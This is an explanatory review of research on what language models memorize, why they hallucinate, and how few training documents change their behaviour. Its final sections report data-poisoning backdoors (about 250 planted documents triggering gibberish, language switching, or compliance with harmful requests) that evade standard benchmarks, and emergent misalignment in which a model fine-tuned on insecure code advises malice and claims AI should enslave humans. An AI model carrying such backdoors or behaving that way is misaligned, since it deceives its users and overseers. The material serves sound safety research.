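Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. They defined an example's memorization score as the probability that a model labels it correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. Leaving out one image at a time would have taken millions of training runs, so they trained each model on a random 70% of the images. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 on a smaller one called CIFAR-100. For any image, they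 could then compare the models that had trained on it with those that hadn't. They also used the same runs to measure each training image's influence on every test image.

On ImageNet, 32% of the training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. That difference is modest, but the evidence on how individual training images affect individual test images is more convincing. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 points. The pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those depended on just one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the 888 test images from 72% to 45%, which accounted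 for nearly all of the 2.5-point drop in overall accuracy.

The strongest pairs were almost all near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, so part of the benefit came from how the dataset was compiled. More than 80% of the pairs were weaker, and most of these showed similar things in separate photographs.

Applying the theory to language models requires some care, because developers usually train image classifiers on the same data many times, so a model sees even a unique image dozens of times, whereas language models often see most of their data only once. A class label also contains far less information than a passage of text. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks, and the 2025 survey treats its results as support. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applied the comparison between training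 with and without an example to ordinary language modelling, measuring the share of tokens a model predicts correctly instead of whether it predicts the label correctly.

### Reciting passages from the training data

Most studies of language models measure verbatim memorization instead. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-Neo models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters the beginning of a training passage and checked whether they produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages completed by 19 percentage points. The share also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies of a passage in the training data, and with the logarithm of the prompt's length. The largest model completed 33% of passages from a 50-token prompt and 65% from a 450-token one.

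The test passages over-represented repeated text, so these percentages are much higher than the rate for the training data as a whole. The largest model had memorized at least 1% of that data. To check that the models weren't just good at predicting text, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Models recited a small share of the passages that had only a few copies.

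Larger models may need fewer copies of a text because the same data fill a smaller share of their capacity. Song and Ye measured how long very small models took to memorize random labels, and found that the time depended almost entirely on this share. By their fitted formula, labels that fill a tenth of a model's capacity take about 37 passes over the data, and labels that fill half of it take about 3,100.

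*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted passages into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, choosing at random whether each passage would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than models trained on 100 billion, although both datasets contained the same copies of the passages. This agrees with the finding that a fact's share of the data matters as well as its number of appearances.

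Wei and colleagues also detected memorization from fewer copies with more sensitive tests. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the loss on it, but verbatim recitation increased only at 16 copies. A single copy of a test question raised accuracy on three benchmarks, including PopQA. One exposure can therefore leave a trace in the weights that recitation tests would not detect.

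### Less memorization with more data

In their experiments on real text, Morris and colleagues counted only the bits that a model saved beyond those saved by a reference model, which had learned general patterns from a much larger dataset. They trained on 64-token pieces of web text after removing all duplicates.

A model trained on a very small dataset could complete every passage in it from the first 32 tokens. As the training set grew, the total amount memorized rose until the model's capacity was full, then fell as the model began to generalize. One theory is that a model without room to store passages separately has to share information between them, and this shared information helps it predict new text. Consistent with this, the loss on new text started to improve at about the point where the data outgrew the model's capacity.

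Even with the largest training sets, the models completed some training passages word for word, but they completed almost exactly the same share of passages they had never seen. Without duplicates in the training data, good prediction could explain all the word-for-word completions in these runs.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) provides similar evidence. It found 1,000 passages that the model OLMo-2-1B could complete from 25 tokens, removed every exact copy from the training data, and trained the model again. The new model still completed a significant fraction of them. Many of the documents the original model had memorized were licences, which tend to circulate in slightly different versions, so removing exact copies leaves many near-copies in the data.

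Recitation tests can also miss information a model has stored. In some of the runs by Morris and colleagues, the model couldn't complete any of the training passages, but its loss still distinguished them from new passages almost perfectly.

### How quickly a single exposure fades

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) followed individual facts through training. They took partly trained OLMo models and continued training them with invented passages added to the data, such as one about the government of Mars. After a single exposure, the model immediately assigned a higher probability to the facts in a passage, but this gain then shrank, quickly at first and then more slowly. When the model saw a passage ten times, 100 training steps apart, the gains accumulated. Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases,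 but those gains faded faster, and by the end of the run copies and paraphrases had left about the same gain.

The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model, but further training did not increase the gain. Chang and colleagues suggest that models know little about rare facts because they forget too much of each one between appearances. Huang and colleagues later proposed a similar explanation. For real text, *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) also found that memorization after one pass was stronger and lasted longer in larger models.

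A passage's position in training can matter as much as the number of copies. Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters, inserting the passages during only part of the run. When the passages appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had memorized none of them by any of the basic tests. The model given them only in the last quarter memorized more than one trained on them throughout. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) tried to detect whether a model had trained on particular passages, and also had more success with those that came late in training.

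*Apertus* (2025), a report on two open models, gives one sign of the opposite effect. Passages introduced in the first 9 trillion tokens seemed more strongly memorized than those introduced in the next 3 trillion. The developers had used a training loss designed to prevent recitation, which skips some of the tokens in each passage. Neither model recited any test passage, even after 128 exposures, so the evidence for this effect comes only from faint traces of memorization.

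Forgetting is much slower when the training mixture still includes some of the original data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compared an open model called Comma with a version trained further on a new mixture, a third of which came from Comma's original corpus. The share of outputs containing at least 50 consecutive tokens from that corpus fell only from 13.6% to 11.4%. Forgotten text can also come back. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), some models lost the ability to produce an email address, then regained it after training on other text that shared pieces of the address.

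### Which rare passages last

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied why models retain some rare passages. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers had published the training data and copies of the models saved throughout training. They picked 32 passages that a fully trained model could recite although each had appeared at most five times in its training data, and 32 recited passages that had appeared more often. For comparison, they added two groups of passages that had appeared about as often as these but that the model couldn't recite.

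At each saved point in training, they simulated another training step and calculated how much each part of it would raise or lower the loss on each passage. For the part that came from the passage itself, they measured how closely its direction matched the direction that would lower the passage's loss, where 1 is a perfect match. For most of training, the figure was 0.3 to 0.4 for the frequent recited passages, about 0.25 for the rare recited ones, and about 0.18 for the passages the model never learned to recite.

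Training on other text interfered with the frequent passages that the model recited, mainly by changing weights in the lowest layers, so the model needed repeated copies to restore them. For the rare passages it recited, this interference averaged close to zero. Eichin and colleagues conclude that a rare passage can last because its memory lies in directions that other text doesn't change. However, interference was also near zero for the rare passages that the model didn't learn, so it can't explain why only some rare passages survive. The stronger match between a passage and its own update is a better candidate explanation.

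Another of their results suggests that many of these passages were never really isolated. After 1,000 steps, less than 1% of the way through training, the loss was already lower on the rare recited passages than on the comparison groups. If the passages' few appearances were spread evenly over the run, the model had seen hardly any of these passages by then, so they must have been easier to predict from the start or shared wording with other text.

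*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) supports the explanation based on shared wording. It matched memorized passages with unmemorized ones that had nearly the same initial loss and improved by nearly the same amount after one training step. The memorized passages usually shared far more wording with the rest of the fine-tuning data. In one group of mathematical web pages, the median overlap was 4,700 eight-token strings for memorized passages and 35 for the others. A set of emails was an exception for one model, but the memorized emails did overlap more when the count used 32-token strings.

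### Can recitation be separated from skill?

If memorizing rare examples improves accuracy, removing what a model has memorized should make it worse at something. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction on a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They estimated how sharply the loss curves as the weights change in different directions, averaged over a large sample of text. Average curvature is high in directions that matter for many texts and low in directions that matter for only a few passages, because changing the weights in those directions doesn't affect the loss on the rest.

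They then removed the low-curvature components from parts of three layers. The model had been able to recite 99.9% of a set of training passages, and after the edit it recited 3.4%. The damage elsewhere varied greatly:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |

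On one word problem, the edited model wrote the same correct steps as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on factual questions fell most for the rarest types. It fell by 78% for the names of companies' chief executives and barely changed for countries' largest cities. The ranking of these types by frequency was approximate, because Merullo and colleagues took it from an earlier model with different training data. Even so, the edit shows that recitation can be largely separated from reasoning, but much less cleanly from knowledge of rare facts.

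*Memorization Sinks* (2025) creates the separation during training by reserving certain neurons for each repeated passage. The method isolated memorization in small models trained on simple stories, but worked less well when the same passage activated different neurons on different occasions. That would be hard to avoid with web text, because the training program would have to recognise reworded copies as the same passage.

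### Reconciling recitation with the threshold for facts

Pythia models recited passages they had seen at most five times, while a model trained by Gu and colleagues recalled almost nothing from biographies it had seen 75 times. The results differ partly because of how the texts were selected. Eichin and colleagues started with passages from an enormous corpus that a model could already recite, while Gu and colleagues measured average recall over every biography they had inserted. Even if a model could recite only one in 1,000 of the passages it saw once, it could still recite a million from a corpus with a billion such passages.

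Near-duplicates probably explain most of the remaining cases. A passage that appears only once may share most of its sentences with a hundred others, so the model sees much of its text far more often than a count of exact copies suggests. The random facts in the invented biographies had no near-duplicates. When Morris and colleagues trained on enough deduplicated real text, their recitation tests also showed no memorization beyond ordinary prediction.

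How much a model seems to have memorized also depends on the test. Reciting a passage can take more stored information than answering a question. At 3 bits per token, 32 tokens of ordinary prose contain 96 bits, about twice as many as the five facts in an invented biography. Recitation can still be easier, because a long prompt identifies the passage much more precisely than a name does, and the model only has to rank each correct token first. If general knowledge of English already makes that token a close second, a very small change in the weights is enough. In *Hubble*, an attacker who knew most of a biography could infer the missing details almost perfectly after the model had trained on 16 copies, but did much worse with only the person's name.

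Less evidence supports the idea that unusual text survives because it causes unusually large updates. Chang and colleagues found that the first exposure to a passage produced the biggest gain, but most of that gain can fade. In the Pythia models, rare passages that the models recited produced updates about the same size as passages they never learned. Recency clearly matters for text seen near the end of training, but it can't account for passages whose loss was already low at the start.

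Feldman's theory doesn't conflict with the threshold, because his learner, unlike a language model, has unlimited storage and can keep every example that might help, however slightly. In his example with 50,000 subgroups, his formula gives a value of roughly 1.1/50,000 for fitting a subgroup seen twice, more than double the 0.47/50,000 for one seen once. When storage is limited, items seen once are therefore the first to be dropped, unless the model can store them in very little space because it has already learned most of their content from other text.

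## What does a model say about facts it did not keep?

A language model that has lost a fact still assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It has learned to give town names a high probability after "the chemist was born in", so it will usually produce one even if it hasn't stored the right one. "I don't know" hardly ever follows such an opening in ordinary text, because writers who don't know a birthplace leave it out. A model therefore tends to replace a lost fact with a plausible wrong answer, which researchers call a hallucination.

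Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. Log-loss encourages this kind of scatter. A model that has stored nothing about a birthday gets the lowest expected log-loss, about 8.5 bits, by giving each of the 365 dates roughly the same probability. The software then picks one of those dates at random, and the answer reads just like one about a birthday the model has stored.

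Two theories explain why a model would make such errors even if every statement in its training data were true. One covers facts that were missing from the data, and the other covers facts that were in the data but that the model has too little memory to hold.

### Facts missing from the training data

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, assumed ideal training data made up of true statements drawn independently from a fixed source, each containing at most one arbitrary fact. Arbitrary facts, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday, are those that can't be worked out from any rule. They also assumed that the model is calibrated, meaning that the statements it produces with a given probability appear about that often in real text.

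The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, approximates how often new text will contain a fact that is absent from the training data. It equals the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once. Removing a random statement from the data leaves its fact missing only if no other statement mentions it. If 20% of the statements are the only ones to mention their fact, the chance of this is 20%, and a new statement should be about as likely to contain an unseen fact.

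A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to claims it has not seen. It cannot tell which of these are true, and the false ones usually far outnumber the true ones, so almost all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. The model can still be right about every fact it has seen once. Those facts matter because their number indicates how much the data left out.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". In their version, with a probability of at least 99%,

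error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of examples whose question is answered only once in the data, *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ is the model's miscalibration. Suppose the data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates. If people come up in questions as often as in the data, a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%, of the questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner with an error rate of no more than about 20%, so the bound can't be raised much.

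The proof rests on the idea that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. It uses the language model to sort a test set that is half true statements and half random falsehoods. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold of one divided by the number of possible falsehoods. The model would write any falsehood above the threshold with at least that probability, which adds directly to its error rate. A true statement below the threshold adds to the error rate indirectly. A calibrated model puts as much total probability below the threshold as real text does, but the true statements there can take up very little of it, so falsehoods must take up the rest. Apart from small corrections, the model's error rate in writing is at least twice its error rate in sorting. Models seldom misspell words because spelling has patterns that make the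 sorting easy, whereas strangers' birthdays have no such patterns.

Training on log-loss pushes a model towards calibration. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the probability threshold, it could lower its loss simply by rescaling those probabilities. Kalai and colleagues point out that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and less so afterwards.

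The theory does not explain why a model would make mistakes about facts that appear several times in its training data. Kalai and Vempala give the example of published papers, whose titles appear in indexes, on web pages and in their authors' CVs. They suggest that models may still invent references partly because their capacity is limited. Smith and colleagues found that larger models gave better references on the same topics, which fits this suggestion.

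### How scoring rewards guesses

A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues therefore regard hallucinations as inevitable only for base models, which are trained to match ordinary text. They blame scoring for many of the errors that remain after post-training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than declining, so developers who choose models by their test scores favour those that guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading rubric suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

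Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold *t* and that a wrong answer should lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses 9 points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − 9(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 0.9. They want the main benchmarks to adopt this rule, because if a separate hallucination test were added instead, all the other benchmarks would still reward guesses. They support the proposal with a proof and a survey of benchmarks, but they did not train models under different scoring rules to measure the effect.

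### Recall as a membership test

In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) ask what kind of errors a model should make when it has too little memory. They set aside the problem of unseen facts by treating any claim outside a fixed list of known facts as false, so a model with enough memory would make no errors.

Guo and Li treat recall as membership testing, which means deciding whether an item belongs to a stored list. Programmers have long used compact structures called Bloom filters for this. A Bloom filter accepts every item on the list, but it saves space by also accepting some items that aren't. Guo and Li imagine a huge collection of plausible claims, of which a small random selection are facts. The model gives each claim a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a fact.

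Their theorem uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x)).

Let *P* be the distribution of the scores that a model gives to facts, and *Q* the distribution of the scores it gives to non-facts. The KL divergence of *P* from *Q* is the average number of extra bits it takes to encode outcomes that follow *P* using a code designed for *Q*. Guo and Li proved that, when facts are a tiny share of all plausible claims, the memory needed per fact is the smallest KL divergence possible within the permitted error. This is a rate-distortion result, with memory as the rate and scoring errors as the distortion. If the model has stored nothing about the facts, their scores follow *Q*, like those of any other claim. The KL divergence is the number of bits per fact needed to make them follow *P* instead.

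Suppose the model must accept every fact but may accept a share ε of the non-facts. *P* then assigns probability 1 to "accept", *Q* assigns it ε, and the sum has a single term, log₂(1/ε). A false-acceptance rate of 1% requires about 6.6 bits per fact, and a rate of 0.1% requires about 10. Each extra bit per fact halves the share of non-facts that the model accepts. If the number of possible claims is unlimited, this share never reaches zero, however large the memory.

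Even at these false-acceptance rates, a model would accept many wrong dates of birth. The past century has about 36,500 possible dates, so a model with a rate of 1% would accept about 365 wrong dates for each person as well as the right one. At 0.1%, it would still accept about 36 wrong dates. Storing the date exactly takes about 15 bits.

### Why some falsehoods get high scores

Guo and Li proved that a model short of memory does best under log-loss by giving every fact and a minority of non-facts the same high score, and all other non-facts a score of zero. It does worse if it forgets some facts or gives middling scores to doubtful claims.

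Suppose training shows facts and non-facts equally often, and the model has 6.6 bits of memory per fact, enough to rule out 99% of the non-facts. The remaining claims are all the facts and 1% of the non-facts, and the facts appear in training 100 times as often as those non-facts. The model can't tell the remaining claims apart, so it minimises log-loss by giving them all a score of 100/101, or about 99%, including the false ones. If the model forgot some facts instead, it would have to give those true claims a score near zero, which would incur a very large log-loss. Any cut-off that rejects the remaining false claims also rejects every fact.

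Guo and Li tested the theory with 15,145 random strings of 15 letters as the facts and all other such strings as non-facts. They trained models of 8,767 to 33,085 parameters to tell the two apart, showing them all the facts and an equal number of new random strings at each step. Most non-facts scored near zero, but some scored as high as the facts. This happened at every model size whenever the facts' scores were tightly bunched. The KL divergence between the two sets of scores was only about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the errors the models made. The models stored close to 2 bits per parameter, as in the experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li.

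The results matched the theory less well when training gave little weight to errors on facts. The scores of both facts and non-facts then spread out, whereas the theory predicts that they gather at one or two values. Giving these errors more weight raised the facts' scores, but it also made the models accept many more falsehoods and store less information per fact. Guo and Li therefore recommend that training emphasise rejecting falsehoods.

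The theory makes the simplifying assumptions that facts have no pattern and that training labels claims as true or false, which ordinary text rarely does. It describes the best possible use of memory, which real training may not find. It also treats all facts alike, so it can't predict which ones a model will drop. No one knows how much memory a real model devotes to arbitrary facts. Guo and Li argue that the amount is far smaller than one would expect from the number of parameters, because common patterns take up capacity first. Gu and colleagues' experiments suggest that facts below the threshold frequency get almost no memory. If so, the KL divergence for those facts is zero, and the model gives them the same scores as plausible falsehoods.

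The two theories imply different remedies. If the minor chemist's birthplace never appeared in the training data, a larger model won't know it either, and the best it can do is decline to answer. If the birthplace did appear but the model had no room for it, more capacity would help. Letting the model search its own training data would also help, which is why Kalai and Vempala suggest it. The errors may look different too. When a model spreads its probability over many dates, as DeepSeek-V3 seems to have done, a user can discover this by asking several times. Repeating the question doesn't expose the falsehoods that Guo and Li's theory describes, because the model gives them the same high score every time.

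### What abstention costs

Developers can train a model to decline when it is unsure, and some recent models do this very well. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, has 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics, which models answer without looking anything up. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort.

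The rate is the share of questions a model got wrong among those it failed to answer correctly, not the share of all its answers that are false. Astra's rate was 59%, but only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

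The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The published figures imply that Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and gave a partial answer or none to more than a third. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly and 22% wrongly. Carbon therefore had the higher net score, 54 to 46, but Fable 5.1 would score higher if the test deducted less than about half a point for each wrong answer. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above zero on the first version of the test. The later version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so models have improved even more than the rise in scores suggests.

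This kind of scoring partly does what Kalai and colleagues asked for. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on these questions a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5% in its overall index of model ability. If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 10%, one more guess raises its expected index score only if the guess is at least 59% likely to be right. HLE-Diamond, another test in the index, still gives credit only for right answers.

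Low hallucination rates are compatible with Guo and Li's theorem, which lets a model accept fewer falsehoods if it also rejects some facts. If the model accepts a share *a* of the facts and a share ε of the non-facts, the memory needed per fact is

a log₂(a/ε) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − ε)).

With 6.64 bits of memory per fact, a model can accept every fact and only 1% of non-facts. The table shows how many facts it must reject to lower that 1% with the same memory, and how much memory it would need to lower it while still accepting every fact.

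| Non-facts accepted | Facts rejected at 6.64 bits per fact | Bits per fact needed to accept every fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 25% | 10.0 |
| 0.01% | 43% | 13.3 |
| 0.0001% | 62% | 19.9 |

Reducing false acceptances tenfold therefore means withholding a quarter of the true facts. The limit applies to any rule for accepting or rejecting claims, including a cut-off on the model's confidence and a series of checks on its answer.

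Real models may need less memory than the theory implies to recognise facts they did not keep, because real questions contain clues. A model can learn that it is usually wrong about obscure chemists, a general rule that takes little memory. The random facts in the theory offer no such clue. Kalai and Vempala also cite several studies that identified false statements from a model's own probabilities or internal activity.

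It is hard to measure how often models withhold answers they have stored, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model had stored the answer. But Calderon and colleagues found that models have more trouble recalling stored facts when those facts are rare. A model trained to decline when recall is uncertain will therefore probably withhold rare facts it has stored more often than common ones.

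## When do a few examples change how a model behaves?

A few hundred documents can give a language model a lasting new behaviour, even when they are scattered among hundreds of billions of tokens of other text. Security researchers have measured this most carefully, because anyone can publish text on the web that a developer may later train on. They study how many documents it takes to plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only in a particular context.

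### 250 documents at every size

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, even 0.1% is an impractical amount of text to plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fixed the number of planted documents instead. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the training data. Each model normally trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, but some models at the two smaller sizes trained on half or twice that amount.

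The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues detected it by measuring perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average log-loss per token and is very high for gibberish. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. With 250 planted documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, no model learned the behaviour. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one.

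They found the same pattern with a subtler behaviour. They resumed training Pythia 6.9B from a copy saved halfway through and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Planted examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data, but success depended mainly on how many of them the model had seen.

Packing many planted examples into the same batch made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on the new behaviour, though they leave this for others to test. The spacing experiments by Huang and colleagues are consistent with this.

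Fine-tuning, or further training an existing model on a smaller dataset, gave much the same result. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many planted examples were needed. GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly.

### Count or share?

These results seem to conflict with the threshold rule for facts, which depends on a fact's share of the training data. Across model sizes, however, the rule itself predicts a nearly constant count. Gu and colleagues found that the threshold frequency falls with model size *M* as 1/M^(a+1). Souly and colleagues increased the training data in proportion to *M*. Multiplying the threshold frequency by the amount of data gives the number of appearances a model needs:

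threshold count ∝ (1/M^(a+1)) × M = 1/M^a.

The largest model was about 22 times the size of the smallest. Gu and colleagues measured *a* as 0.15 or 0.28, depending on the method, so the largest model should need between 1.6 and 2.4 times fewer documents than the smallest. Doses of 100, 250 and 500 documents are too widely spaced to distinguish this from a constant count. For example, if the smallest model needed 245 documents, the largest would need roughly 100 to 150, and both would fail with 100 and succeed with 250. The training curves slightly favour a constant count, because models of every size picked up the behaviour at similar points in training with 500 documents. But a modest difference could easily go undetected with only three runs per setting.

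The runs that used the same model but varied the amount of training text are a harder test of the rule. If only the planted documents' share of the text mattered, a model trained on four times as much text would need four times as many planted documents.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Planted documents | Tokens per planted document | Behaviour learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 100 | 60 million | No |
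| 600 million | 24 billion | 250 | 96 million | Yes |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 100 | 200 million | No |
| 2 billion | 80 billion | 250 | 320 million | Yes |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 250 | 1.04 billion | Yes |

At both of the smaller sizes, the behaviour failed at a higher share and succeeded at a lower one. Share alone can't explain that.

The most likely explanation is that all of these documents appeared often enough to exceed the threshold. In the biography experiments, the threshold for a model with 410 million parameters was about one appearance per 380 million tokens. Adjusted for model size, the threshold would be about one per 600 million tokens for the 600-million-parameter model, which learned the behaviour from one document per 96 million. For the largest model, the adjusted threshold would be one appearance per 20 to 32 billion tokens, so the planted documents were 20 to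 30 times as frequent as necessary. This is a long extrapolation, and a planted document differs from a mention of a birthday, but the margin is wide.

Gu and colleagues also found that, well above the threshold, the number of exposures determined how soon a model learned the biographies. It seems, then, that a model can learn information only if the information makes up a large enough share of the training data, and that the number of exposures determines how soon this happens. A hundred documents made up a large enough share, but there were too few of them for the model to learn.

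Storing a behaviour can also save far more bits per stored bit than storing a fact. One stored bit of a birth date saves one bit each time the date comes up, whereas a rule such as "gibberish follows this phrase" applies to many tokens at once. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, a small model predicting English needed about 7 extra bits to encode each random token. Suppose a model takes 20 tokens of gibberish to stop predicting English. Storing the rule would then save 140 bits each time the phrase appears. If the rule takes 30 bits to store, each stored bit saves almost five bits per appearance.

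Whether a few examples are enough also depends on the context in which they appear. Training on text about other chemists keeps pulling a model's guess about the minor chemist's birthplace towards theirs. Planted examples that use a phrase nobody else uses have no common pattern to displace, because ordinary text contains almost nothing about what follows that phrase. Later training on ordinary text therefore puts little direct pressure on the model to unlearn them. A few hundred examples of an unusual response to an ordinary question would face much more competition, and the experiments with gibberish and German don't show how many a model would need to learn such a response.

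### How planted behaviour fades

When Souly and colleagues trained the Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the switch to German slowly became less reliable. In one test, they trained a nearly finished model on five batches of only planted examples, out of about 143,000 batches in the whole run. The success rate then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean training steps, so each step reduced it less than the one before. The way they mixed the planted examples into the data also affected how quickly the behaviour faded, but they tried too few mixtures to find a pattern. The backdoored model scored within about one percentage point of the original on standard benchmarks, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the change.

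Post-training was more effective at removing planted behaviour. In a small supplementary experiment, supervised fine-tuning removed the behaviours that Souly and colleagues had planted in pretraining. They warn against reading much into this, because Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors can persist through post-training, especially in larger models. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning a model that was already trained, and they used more realistic post-training.

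The experiments also don't show how the number of examples needed grows with the complexity of the behaviour. The behaviours tested, gibberish and a change of language, are simple and easy to measure. Behaviours that involve many actions may need more examples. Models with 13 billion parameters are also small by current standards.

### From insecure code to bad advice

Just after the Pythia models learned to switch to German in response to a planted trigger phrase, they sometimes also switched after similar phrases. Further training on clean text quickly removed the response to similar phrases, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. This effect was small, but fine-tuning can have much wider effects.

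Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

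Betley and colleagues ran several comparisons to narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of secure code did not make models misaligned, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. That code was just as unsafe, but writing it no longer implied that the assistant was deceiving anyone. They also trained models on only 500 distinct insecure examples, repeated to keep the number of training steps the same. These models were less misaligned, so repetition did not make up for having fewer distinct examples. The 250 documents that planted gibberish are therefore a poor guide to how many examples this kind of change takes.

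*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this spread, which researchers now call emergent misalignment, from an older problem in which fine-tuning only makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A model that has lost some of its refusals can still answer ordinary questions in good faith, but emergent misalignment changes those answers too. Later studies produced it in several model families and sizes, and with adapters so small that they can shift a layer's output in only one direction.

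### Why a general trait may be easier to learn

The insecure-code examples contain no questions about ruling the world, so changing the model's answers to such questions doesn't affect the training loss on those examples. A model that writes insecure code and otherwise behaves as before fits the examples well, and so does a model that has become malicious in general. Which one training produces depends on which is easier to reach from the existing weights.

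The general trait may well take less information to encode than a narrow exception. The exception needs a condition as well as a behaviour, such as writing insecure code when a user asks for help with a program but staying honest everywhere else. A language model has already learned from ordinary text how malicious people talk about many subjects, so training could produce the general trait by making that pattern more prominent.

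Soligo and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. They trained models that misbehaved only on the narrow task, but they had to add a penalty based on KL divergence to keep the models' other answers close to the original ones. The general solution, in which a model misbehaves across tasks, achieved a lower loss and withstood random disturbances better, so ordinary fine-tuning favours it.

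Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also looked for a model that learned a narrow fine-tuning task without changing elsewhere. They varied the learning schedule for one such task. Among the runs that learned the task well, they found none with better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. This result covers only the schedules they tried, but it is what one would expect if the general solution is easier to find than the narrow one.

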